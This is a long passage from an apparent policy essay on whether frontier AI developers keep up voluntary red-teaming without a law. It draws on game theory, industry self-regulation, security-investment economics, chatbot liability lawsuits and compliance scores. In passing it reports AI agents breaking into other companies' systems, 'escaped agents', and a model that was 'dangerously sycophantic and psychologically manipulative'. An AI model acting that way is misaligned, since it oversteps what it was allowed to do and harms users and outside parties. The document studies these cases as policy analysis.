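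A penalty also works only on the developers subject to it. The same problem arises between countries: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the United States can't pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". Hassabis would address this by applying the tests to every frontier model sold in the American market, wherever its developer is based. That would protect American companies from untested competition at home but not abroad.

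### Repeated releases

Real developers compete again at the next release, which can make cooperation possible without a law. Suppose each developer starts by testing fully, continues as long as its rival does, and permanently shortens its testing if the rival ever shortens its own.

A developer that breaks this pattern gets 10 instead of 8 once, a gain of 2. From the next release onwards it gets 5 instead of 8, a loss of 3 every time. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how much the developer cares about later releases. Let *w* be the weight it gives to a point from the next release compared with a point from this one. The release after that has a weight of *w*², and so on. The future losses add up to 3*w*/(1 − *w*) in today's points. Full testing continues if this total is at least as large as the gain of 2, which is true when *w* is 0.4 or more.

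A weight of 0.4 is easy to meet, because most companies value next year's profit at much more than 40% of this year's, and model releases are now less than a year apart. If the game included nothing more, it would support leaving testing voluntary.

However, the result depends on each developer seeing what the other has done. Suppose B learns of A's shortened test one release late. A now collects 10 twice before B retaliates, so the weight needed to deter A rises from 0.4 to about 0.63, or to about 0.8 if the delay is three releases. If B never finds out, A gets 10 every time, and no weight is high enough. Secrecy about testing therefore breaks the cooperation even between developers who care a great deal about the future.

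B would notice that it was losing sales but could not be sure why. A may have cut its tests, hired better engineers, or found software that does six weeks of testing in one. If B wrongly guesses that A has cheated and shortens its own tests in response, it ends an arrangement that was working.

Companies may also come to give less weight to how rivals will respond in future. A company that expects one release to give it a lasting lead has little reason to worry about its rival's response at the next. In its June blueprint, quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI expects competitive pressure to grow as AI speeds up its own development.

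In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, called on the frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a joint limit to the pace of development that third parties could verify. They wanted this limit because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but said it would not replace government action.

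Disclosure laws could also help more than their small fines suggest. Before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic noted that the law would require some transparency practices that laboratories had adopted voluntarily. Such a law makes it harder for a developer to stop publishing when it has something to hide. However, the reports that California requires need not state how many days the testers had, which is what a rival would most want to know. The game thus supports a law that makes testing visible almost as strongly as it supports one that makes testing compulsory. The coalition disagrees and says that transparency will fall short without binding standards.

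### What the view predicts

If competition weakens testing, companies should cut the time they give testers, especially when a rival has just launched or is about to. They should also test for a narrower range of dangers, keeping the tests that outsiders can check and dropping the rest. A company with no close rival should face much less pressure to cut the time or the range.

If testing weakens without a legal mandate, we would also expect developers to start making their promises conditional on what their rivals do. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. This fits the prediction, although a pledge to pause is different from a pledge to test. Conditional promises can also sustain testing, because in the repeated game each developer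 keeps testing fully so that the other will too. But a company can use such a promise as an excuse to test less if it doesn't have to show that its rival has cut testing.

Shorter tests alone would not prove the view, since automated attacks may make up for the lost time. The clearest evidence would come from testing that the European duty doesn't cover, either because it took place before August 2025 or because the developer uses the model only for its own research.

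### Customers could change the payoffs

The game assumes that a developer gains by shortening its tests when its rival does not. Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that this is wrong because customers prefer a carefully tested model. Suppose the developer that shortens its tests loses enough customers to its rival that its payoff falls from 10 to 7 and the rival's rises from 4 to 6. A developer whose rival tests fully then gets 8 from testing fully and 7 from shortening. If the rival shortens, it gets 6 from testing fully and 5 from shortening. Both developers therefore test fully, even without a law.

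A milder reaction might be enough. If the developer that shortens its testing gets 7 and the one that tests fully still gets only 4, each does best by copying the other. Full testing can then last as long as each developer expects the other to keep doing it. An insurer or a large buyer could equally impose the penalty for shortening tests.

This reply is strong because it disputes the numbers that produce the dilemma, but the evidence for it is thin so far. Hassabis told Axios that being tested as a frontier developer would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have" (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Under his plan, however, a company would earn that status by building a powerful enough model, so the prestige would reward capability more than careful testing. NTIA, by contrast, cites a comment arguing that market incentives, if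 they have any effect, probably favour lax audits. Neither Hassabis's remark nor the comment measures what customers do.

Secrecy is an obstacle here too, but a developer that believed the reply could publish the length, scope and results of its tests and invite buyers to compare them with those of its competitors.

Comparing the number of days testers had before each release with the dates of rival launches would help show whether testing lasts without a mandate. If testing time falls when a competitor is close to launching, and more efficient methods don't explain the fall, the case for a mandate is much stronger. Records of sales and contract renewals after a developer's cuts to testing become public would also help. If enough business customers leave to outweigh the value of launching early, the developer has a reason to restore the tests without a law.

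## The case that outside pressure short of a mandate decides

On the third view, a testing programme survives if someone outside the company can find out when it weakens and can penalise the company for it. That could be a customer, an insurer or a senator with a bill that might pass. The company still acts in its own interest, but its ordinary business losses are too small or too slow to keep it testing without outside pressure. In the game with two developers, that pressure would serve the same purpose as the fine.

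*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a short race between AI developers who can choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely. Voluntary agreements led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario considered, whether the signatories or an institution punished breaches. The result depends on that punishment, so it is not evidence that unenforced promises work.

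### Testing more to head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) uses a model of pollution to explain why companies might restrain themselves before any law exists. Companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Companies that clean up enough at the start can leave consumers with too little to gain for a campaign to be worthwhile.

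We can apply the same reasoning to red-teaming with some invented numbers. Suppose developers give their testers one week, and a bill would require five more. For each extra week, campaigners gain 2 points and the developers, acting together, lose 1. The developers would lose another point by opposing the bill.

If campaigners lose 3 points by campaigning and the bill has an even chance of passing, they can expect to gain 5 points (half of 10) from it, so they campaign. If the developers volunteer two extra weeks, the bill would add only three more. The expected gain then falls to 3 points, which only offsets the 3 the campaigners would lose, so they don't campaign. The developers lose 2 points by volunteering, but would lose 3.5 on average in a fight (1 from lobbying and 2.5 from an even chance of five extra weeks).

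| Chance that the bill passes | Cost of a campaign | Extra weeks the developers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | 3 points | 3 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 points | 2 |
| 1 in 5 | 3 points | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 point | 0, because fighting is cheaper |

Voluntary effort therefore rises with the threat of a law and should fall once the threat fades. When the bill's chance of passing drops to one in five, a campaign is no longer worthwhile even if developers volunteer nothing. More surprisingly, the last row shows that campaigners who can organise very cheaply would stand down only for four extra weeks, and developers would rather risk the bill passing than volunteer that much.

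Maxwell and colleagues also found that American states with more members of conservation groups had lower toxic releases per dollar of industrial output, which fits the theory. They thought compulsory publication of those releases had helped by making it easier for critics to inform themselves. California's disclosure law could have a similar effect on AI testing.

Companies volunteer less when they can't coordinate, because each would like the others to pay for preventing a law. Some effort can still survive if each company knows that its own contribution determines whether there is a bill.

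Maxwell and colleagues' theory assumes that voluntary effort is binding, as when a factory installs cleaner machinery. That assumption fits AI testing badly, because a developer can promise three weeks of testing while Congress debates a bill and return to one week after the bill fails. Campaigners who foresee this have less reason to stop pushing for a law. The threat of legislation can sustain a red-teaming programme only if it outlasts the particular bill or the developer's promise is hard to take back.

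### An industry scheme as a club

Pressure can also come from other companies in the same industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. Outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so they blame the whole industry, which gives careful companies a reason to police careless ones. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls an industry's shared reputation a "reputation commons". If outsiders could tell companies apart, each would earn its own reputation and have much less need for a joint scheme.

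Companies can free ride on a shared reputation, since each benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it does the work. Some stay out of the industry's voluntary scheme, while others join but do little, using membership as cover. Lenox found that dirtier companies tended to join Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's scheme, which let members monitor themselves. Membership can also make a company less careful, because the company can cite it in court as evidence that it took reasonable care.

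Entry rules, outside checks and expulsion are meant to deal with these problems, but an industry body has limited means of enforcing them. Lenox explains that competition law stops companies from jointly boycotting a rival, fines may attract the attention of competition authorities, and a member that dislikes its punishment can leave. Large companies may keep a scheme going anyway if they would lose the most from its collapse.

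Two chemical-industry schemes show how much the rules can differ. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the manufacturers who ran Responsible Care had expelled no members by 2000, and only about half had taken up its optional verification. The verifiers checked, for instance, that a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The association of chemical distributors was much stricter. It removed three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside verifier, and later removed nine more for refusing on-site audits.

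The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict, because they depended on manufacturers who were already inspecting them one by one and could stop doing business with them. A single outside audit saved trouble. Some manufacturers still wanted more than a check of written procedures, and 18 of them paid for inspections of what distributors actually did, such as how they unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a group of banks or hospitals that refused to rent a model until testers they chose had attacked it.

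*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper, treats frontier AI safety as a free-rider problem. It argues that one careless developer could devastate the entire industry, but that competition gives each developer a strong incentive to cut corners and leave its rivals with most of the damage. The paper proposes that an insurer police developers. This would require a law making them buy insurance, so the proposal falls between outside pressure and a mandate.

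A 2026 poll offers some support for the idea that AI companies share a reputation. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, 73% of Americans polled in September worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the poll asked about AI companies as a group, so it can't show whether people would have distinguished between them.

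### The Frontier Model Forum and its possible successor

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to such a club. According to its *Our mission*, it identifies good safety practice, supports research and helps developers share information about dangers. Its members fund it, and their representatives make up its board. In June 2025 it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

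Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets substantive entry rules. An applicant must be able to build or deploy frontier models, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and support research that includes third-party evaluations. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, a power that is one of the four things a red-teaming programme needs to keep. The rules set no minimum testing time or budget and include no procedure for auditing or expelling members.

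| Scheme | Condition of entry | Outside checks | Expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 2000 | Adopt the code | Optional | None |
| Chemical distributors, to 2000 | Adopt the code | Compulsory | At least 12 memberships ended |
| Frontier Model Forum | Evidence of capability and safety processes | None in its entry rules | None in its entry rules |

The Forum therefore does more to select members than to keep them careful afterwards, and it can't reach companies that stay outside. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that Elon Musk's xAI is the only major laboratory that doesn't belong. He wants Congress to make membership compulsory and put the Forum under a government agency. His model is FINRA, the industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision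 of the Securities and Exchange Commission. That would be a mandate, although the industry would write most of its details.

A less drastic remedy is to give an industry body independent testers. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats the Forum as an example of self-regulation in which no trusted, independent third party vouches for a company's assurances. The paper allows that a consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could fill the gap.

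Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 but have not said how it would enforce its rules.

The planned body also has a membership problem. Li Jia's Chinese-language account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face the body's first round of assessments. These developers can free-ride if they are left out, but if they join under rules that three rivals wrote, they may suspect those rivals of protecting their own market. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports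 that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

### When the threat of federal law fell and rose

The threat of federal regulation fell sharply when President Trump revoked the Biden reporting order in January 2025, so if the theory is right, companies should have done less testing from then on. The safety frameworks that companies published the following month, including one from xAI that Wildeford lists, are only weak evidence against the theory, because many of the companies had already promised them and a company can publish a framework on time while cutting the testing behind it.

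Later events fit the theory better. Thomas reports that by April 2026 Anthropic had abandoned a safety guarantee for new models and OpenAI had cut its testing time before release. Thomas blames competition for both, as supporters of a mandate would. A weaker threat of law and stronger competition would have pushed the companies in the same direction, so these changes can't show which mattered more.

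Companies also kept bargaining with the government after the threat had receded. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies asking for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that federal agencies develop the ability to assess powerful models quickly. A company bargaining this way has a reason to keep cooperating with government testers even when a testing law is unlikely.

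Pressure returned in September 2026, with the reports of escaped agents, public resignations from the laboratories, several bills in Congress and an election coming on 3 November. OpenAI confirmed the plan for a standards body on 15 September, and the White House Accord followed two weeks later. Basu summed up the Accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

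Developers made more pledges after the election. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising shutdown mechanisms, though CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In December, several developers accepted ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

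This sequence matches what the theory predicts about promises, but it is much weaker evidence about testing, because a company can sign a pledge without giving its red team more time or money.

The history of the standards body also gives reason to doubt that companies volunteer only to avoid a law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, and began planning their own body after a draft executive order stalled. Li reports that the order stalled because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The three may have wanted mild supervision to prevent something stricter, or they may equally have wanted a rule that bound their rivals.

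Timing alone can't settle the cause. The escaped agents alarmed legislators, but they also showed the companies that their own controls were failing, which would be a reason to test more even without pressure from Congress. The federal threat also coincided with Europe's duty to test, which began in August 2025, and with California passing and then implementing its own law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying that law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

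A better test would follow the method of the pollution study and compare companies that faced different threats of legislation at the same time. The federal bills of 2026 were mostly about catastrophic dangers at frontier developers. If fear of legislation drives testing, developers should have expanded their tests for biological weapons and loss of control more than their tests for ordinary fraud, and retailers that only deploy a model should have changed little. The escaped agents would also have prompted tests for loss of control, so the comparison would be clearer for biological weapons.

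### What the other two camps reply

Supporters of a mandate object that safety should not depend on pressure that can disappear after an election. Public anger also tends to peak after an accident, but red-teaming has to happen before one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and that no institution can force a laboratory bound only by such commitments to change, delay or withdraw a release.

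Part of this objection can be answered. Customers, insurers, state governments and foreign regulators don't all change course when the White House does, so a company that answers to several of them is less exposed to one election. Laws can be repealed too, though that is usually harder than quietly dropping a promise. But this defence relies partly on California and the EU, where the pressure comes from laws. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) credits industry consortia in aviation and nuclear power with a key part in improving safety, but both industries also have government regulators.

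Outside pressure may be most useful as preparation for a law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, but that it could build what formal regulation needs, such as standards and bodies able to assess compliance.

Those who trust self-interest draw the opposite conclusion, that a law is unnecessary if pressure works. An essay in City Journal praises a paper by the legal scholar Aram Gavoor for showing that self-regulation "can be economically rational rather than merely aspirational". The model of Maxwell and colleagues gives this argument some support. Under the conditions they set out, companies and consumers are both better off when voluntary action prevents a political fight, partly because neither has to pay for the fight.

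If legislators took this argument as a reason to rule out a testing law for good, they would remove the pressure that keeps developers testing. Testing enough to head off a law may also not be enough to prevent harm. In the worked example, the developers stop at three weeks of testing because that is enough to keep campaigners from pushing for a law, and they would stop there even if the danger called for ten. Maxwell and colleagues reached a similar result for pollution, finding that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society and that voluntary action can fall even further short.

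## How much of the damage from a failure the company itself pays for

The retailer pays for every fraudulent refund made through the returns form trick, so it has a good reason to pay people to find the hole. In another of the testers' attacks, a man poses as a woman's husband to get her address from the agent. If he succeeds, she may be in danger, while the shop loses a customer and perhaps pays a lawyer. The private loss is the part of the damage that the company itself pays for, and the social loss is the total damage to everyone, including the company.

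Self-interest can sustain a serious testing programme only if the company's own loss from a failure is large enough, or if customers, courts and insurers can make it larger.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, in which they worked out how much a company should spend to protect its information. Their model needs only a few quantities:

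- *v* is the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing extra.
- *L* is the loss if the breach happens.
- *z* is what the company spends on security.
- α (alpha) measures how much protection each dollar buys.

In the simplest version, spending *z* reduces the chance of a breach from *v* to *v*/(α*z* + 1), with diminishing returns. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the chance, the second cuts it to a third of its original level, and the third to a quarter.

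The company wants to minimise its total expected cost, which is the expected loss that remains plus the spending:

*vL*/(α*z* + 1) + *z*

One more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by α*vL*/(α*z* + 1)². The company should keep spending until that saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, which happens when (α*z* + 1)² = *v*α*L*. Solving for *z* gives the best level of spending:

*z* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1)/α

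If *v*α*L* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the best spending is zero.

Gordon and Loeb also proved an upper limit on the best amount to spend for two classes of functions. One class includes the simple formula above, and in the other the chance of a breach falls exponentially with spending. In both, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. For the simple formula, the limit is 25%. The best amount may be lower than these limits, and the limits don't hold for every plausible function. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the best amount can reach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own general assumptions.

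To apply the model to red-teaming, we can treat *v* as the chance of a serious failure after release. The spending *z* has to cover repairs as well as testing, because finding a flaw doesn't lower the chance of failure unless someone acts on it. No one has measured α for AI red-teaming, so we can use the model to show how a company's share of the damage affects its spending, but not to set a budget.

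### Ten times the damage, three and a half times the spending

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of a serious failure (*v* = 0.5) and α is 0.00001 per dollar. A failure would cost the company $10 million and do $100 million of damage in total.

| | If the company counts only its own loss | If it counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a failure | $10 million | $100 million |
| Best spending | $0.61 million | $2.14 million |
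| Remaining chance of failure | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Expected damage to everyone | $7.1 million | $2.2 million |

The missing $1.53 million of spending would prevent about $4.8 million of expected damage, but the company would keep only a tenth of that saving, $0.48 million. A manager who refuses to spend $1.53 million to save the company $0.48 million has calculated correctly, and may understand the danger as well as any regulator.

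If a failure would cost the company less than $200,000, its best spending is zero, however much other people would lose.

At the company's best level of spending, the formula gives a remaining chance of failure of √(*v*/(α*L*)), which is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss that the company counts. A company that pays for a tenth of the damage therefore leaves the chance of failure about 3.2 (√10) times as high as is best for society, and one that pays for a hundredth leaves it ten times as high. These ratios hold for any *v* and α at which the company spends something, so they can be used even though α is unknown.

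The size of the budget, by contrast, depends heavily on α. If better software made every dollar ten times as effective, the company would do best to spend about $210,000 instead of $610,000, and its remaining chance of failure would fall from 7.1% to 2.2%.

Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model in 2015 to include harm to outsiders. They showed that this raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. In the example, outsiders can expect to lose $45 million if the company spends nothing, so the ceiling on the extra spending is about $16.6 million, far above the $1.53 million that the formula gives. Their paper is purely mathematical and uses no sample of companies, so it explains why a company that ignores outsiders will spend too little, but not how much of the damage outsiders bear in practice. The US Council of Economic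 Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes the same argument about computer security in general, calling the result "rational underinvestment".

A company's wealth also limits its private loss. A start-up with $2 million can lose at most $2 million to a $100 million judgment, and in the example it would spend only about $220,000. Large developers can pay far more, but an epidemic started with a model's help could do more damage than any company is worth. Liability law is therefore weakest against the dangers that frontier red teams were set up to find.

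### What breaches have cost companies

Nobody has collected data on enough AI failures to estimate how much a company itself loses from a typical one. The closest substitute is research on computer break-ins, and its findings conflict.

Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, examined whether companies had a financial reason to adopt the voluntary security framework that President Barack Obama ordered in 2013. He studied more than 12,000 incidents, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing, and counted expenses such as investigating the breach, notifying customers and dealing with lawsuits. A typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue, roughly what it spent on computer security in a year. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) adds that these costs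 were generally lower than companies' losses from fraud, theft, corruption or bad debt.

If AI failures are like this, most companies have little financial reason to pay for a thorough red team. But a company deciding how much to test should consider the average loss, which is higher than the typical one because a few incidents cost far more than the rest.

Studies of share prices find larger losses, because investors also react to the sales they expect a company to lose. The Council of Economic Advisers looked at 290 reports of cyber incidents at 186 listed companies between 2000 and 2017. On average the companies lost about 0.8% of their market value in the week after the news, or $498 million each. The median loss was about $15 million, so here too a few very large losses account for most of the average.

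A company's losses depend partly on the type of breach. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, found a significant loss for shareholders when attackers took personal financial information, and this loss was much larger than the company's out-of-pocket costs. In their theory, an attack should not damage a company's reputation if investors and customers already understood its risks. A large fall in the share price therefore suggests that people have learned something bad about the company.

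Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, an earlier version of the research covering attacks from 2005 to 2017, found that companies lost about 1% of their market value when attackers took such information. These companies also cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened their risk management. No law required the boards to do either, so this is some of the better evidence that self-interest works. However, the boards acted after the damage, while a red team has to find the weakness beforehand.

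The American retailer Target suffered a large loss after thieves stole its customers' card details in 2013. The direct costs, including legal settlements, came to $292 million. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* also reports that Target's earnings before interest and taxes fell from $5.52 billion to $3.94 billion. The breach probably caused only part of that fall, because Target was also losing heavily on its expansion into Canada.

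These findings are compatible because most incidents cost the company little, while a few that make customers fear for their own money cost it a lot. A company that follows its own interest will test hardest for failures that its customers would notice and mind. Neither line of research measures what customers lost, so we can't tell from either whether companies pay for half of the damage or a hundredth of it.

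### The lawsuits against chatbot makers

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes to outsiders. Since 2024, bereaved families have brought lawsuits that test whether courts will do this to AI companies.

In the first prominent case, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". Other developers learned that such a case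 can cost money, but not how much, because the parties kept the terms private.

OpenAI faces many more claims. Edelson PC, a law firm that represents several of the families, filed the first wrongful-death suit against the company in August 2025, for the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine (Edelson PC, 2026). Seven more suits followed that November. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases in one San Francisco court (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

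Other cases concern violence against third parties. In April 2026, families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits over a school shooting there in February. They claim that OpenAI was negligent because it had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). That same month, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate case about a murder and suicide while the California proceedings continued. His decision was about which court should hear the case and did not settle whether OpenAI was at fault.

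On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Later that month the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

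None of the death cases against OpenAI had produced a reported verdict by 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. For now, the company's own losses from a chatbot death are legal fees, undisclosed settlements, bad publicity and the risk of a large judgment. These probably give a developer enough reason to test how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, but much less reason to test for harms that victims could never trace to a particular model.

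### What plaintiffs do with test records

A plaintiff's lawyer can ask a court to make the company hand over relevant documents before trial, including red-team reports, launch schedules and messages between staff. These can help prove several things.

The November 2025 suits against OpenAI claim that it released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune (2025)). A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them when it shouldn't. If the families can produce those warnings, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

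Knowledge matters so much because, under product law, a company may be liable for failing to warn customers about a danger that it knew of or could have discovered. In his April ruling, Seeborg wrote that such claims depend on the specific risks the defendants knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal). A test that showed a chatbot encouraging suicide would therefore not automatically prove that its maker knew it might encourage murder. OpenAI relies on the same principle in defending a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

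Records can also show who made the decision. Further Tumbler Ridge suits, filed around the start of September 2026, allege that public-relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the attacker's account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this account. The record came from monitoring users, not from red-teaming, but a lawyer could use a red-team report in the same way. In California, a jury can add punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensating the victim, if the company consciously disregarded people's safety. The plaintiff generally has to show that a senior person took part in or approved the conduct, so a report that an executive read and rejected is stronger evidence than one that stopped with a junior engineer.

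A developer can't protect itself simply by not testing, because a lack of records can be damaging too. The eight states accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing. Testing itself can also lead to a claim. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

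### The danger of writing a finding down

A company's own safety tests can be used against it in court, as happened to Ford over the Pinto. The tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, and they strengthened the case brought by lawyers for a badly burned boy. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in 1981, citing evidence that Ford's management knew of the weakness and had inexpensive ways to fix it.

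A company that tests its AI system faces the same risk, because a written finding can increase its loss *L* in court if the failure happens anyway. The Gordon–Loeb model leaves this out by assuming that spending lowers the chance of a failure but doesn't change *L*.

Suppose that in the earlier example a record of prior knowledge would raise the company's loss from $10 million to $15 million. If the company spends its $610,000 on tests and repairs, its remaining chance of failure is 7.1%. Its expected loss is then about $1.06 million, and its total cost is about $1.67 million. Doing nothing would cost it $5 million on average, so testing is still much cheaper. Doing nothing would become cheaper only if the record raised the loss to more than six times the original $10 million.

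Suppose instead that the company spends $200,000 on a red team, ignores the report and makes no repairs. The chance of failure is still 50%, but the loss is now $15 million, so the total expected cost rises to $7.7 million. The law thus gives a company a strong reason to avoid testing if it expects to ignore the findings, but little reason if it will act on them.

Lawyers try to reduce this risk by bringing the work under legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. The company has its outside law firm hire the testers, who report to the lawyers. Target used two teams after its breach, one to investigate for business purposes and one to inform its lawyers. In 2015 a court largely allowed Target to withhold the second team's work.

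Having lawyers direct an investigation doesn't always keep the report out of court. After a breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, a law firm directed the investigation by the security company Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to hand over the report anyway, because Mandiant already worked for the bank and would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. A red team that routinely tests every release would have similar trouble showing that its work is mainly for lawyers. Privilege also protects communications, not facts, so an opposing lawyer can still question a tester under oath about what the system did.

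Secrecy of this kind can make the testing less useful. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports or to write no report at all, and restricted who could see the findings. There seems to be no comparable study of AI red teams, but the same advice would badly harm their work. The retailer's engineers needed the exact wording of the attack to repair the returns form, and the manager needed to know that it worked six times in twenty to weigh the repairs.

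Safe-harbour laws, which reward a company for taking a stated precaution, can offset some of this risk, and insurance can spread the cost of a judgment. Without these, a cautious lawyer may suggest testing only for problems the company already intends to fix. The red team would keep its staff and budget, and nearly all of its findings would lead to repairs, but it would stop looking for the faults that are most expensive to correct, including any that might require the company to cancel a release.

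## What AI companies have done with their voluntary testing since 2023

A red team can avoid expensive faults and still look thorough to outsiders, who usually see only the company's published summary. For the same reason, researchers know a good deal about what companies have promised and disclosed about voluntary testing since 2023, but much less about how long the tests took or what the tests changed.

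### What the White House signatories could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the commitments first announced in July 2023. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of which concern red-teaming: whether a company attacked its own systems, whether it brought in outsiders to attack them, and whether the tests covered every danger the commitments listed, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

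The average company earned 53% of the points overall but only 35% for red-teaming.

| Red-teaming score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 67% | Google, Meta, Nvidia |
| 33% | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 0% | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce |

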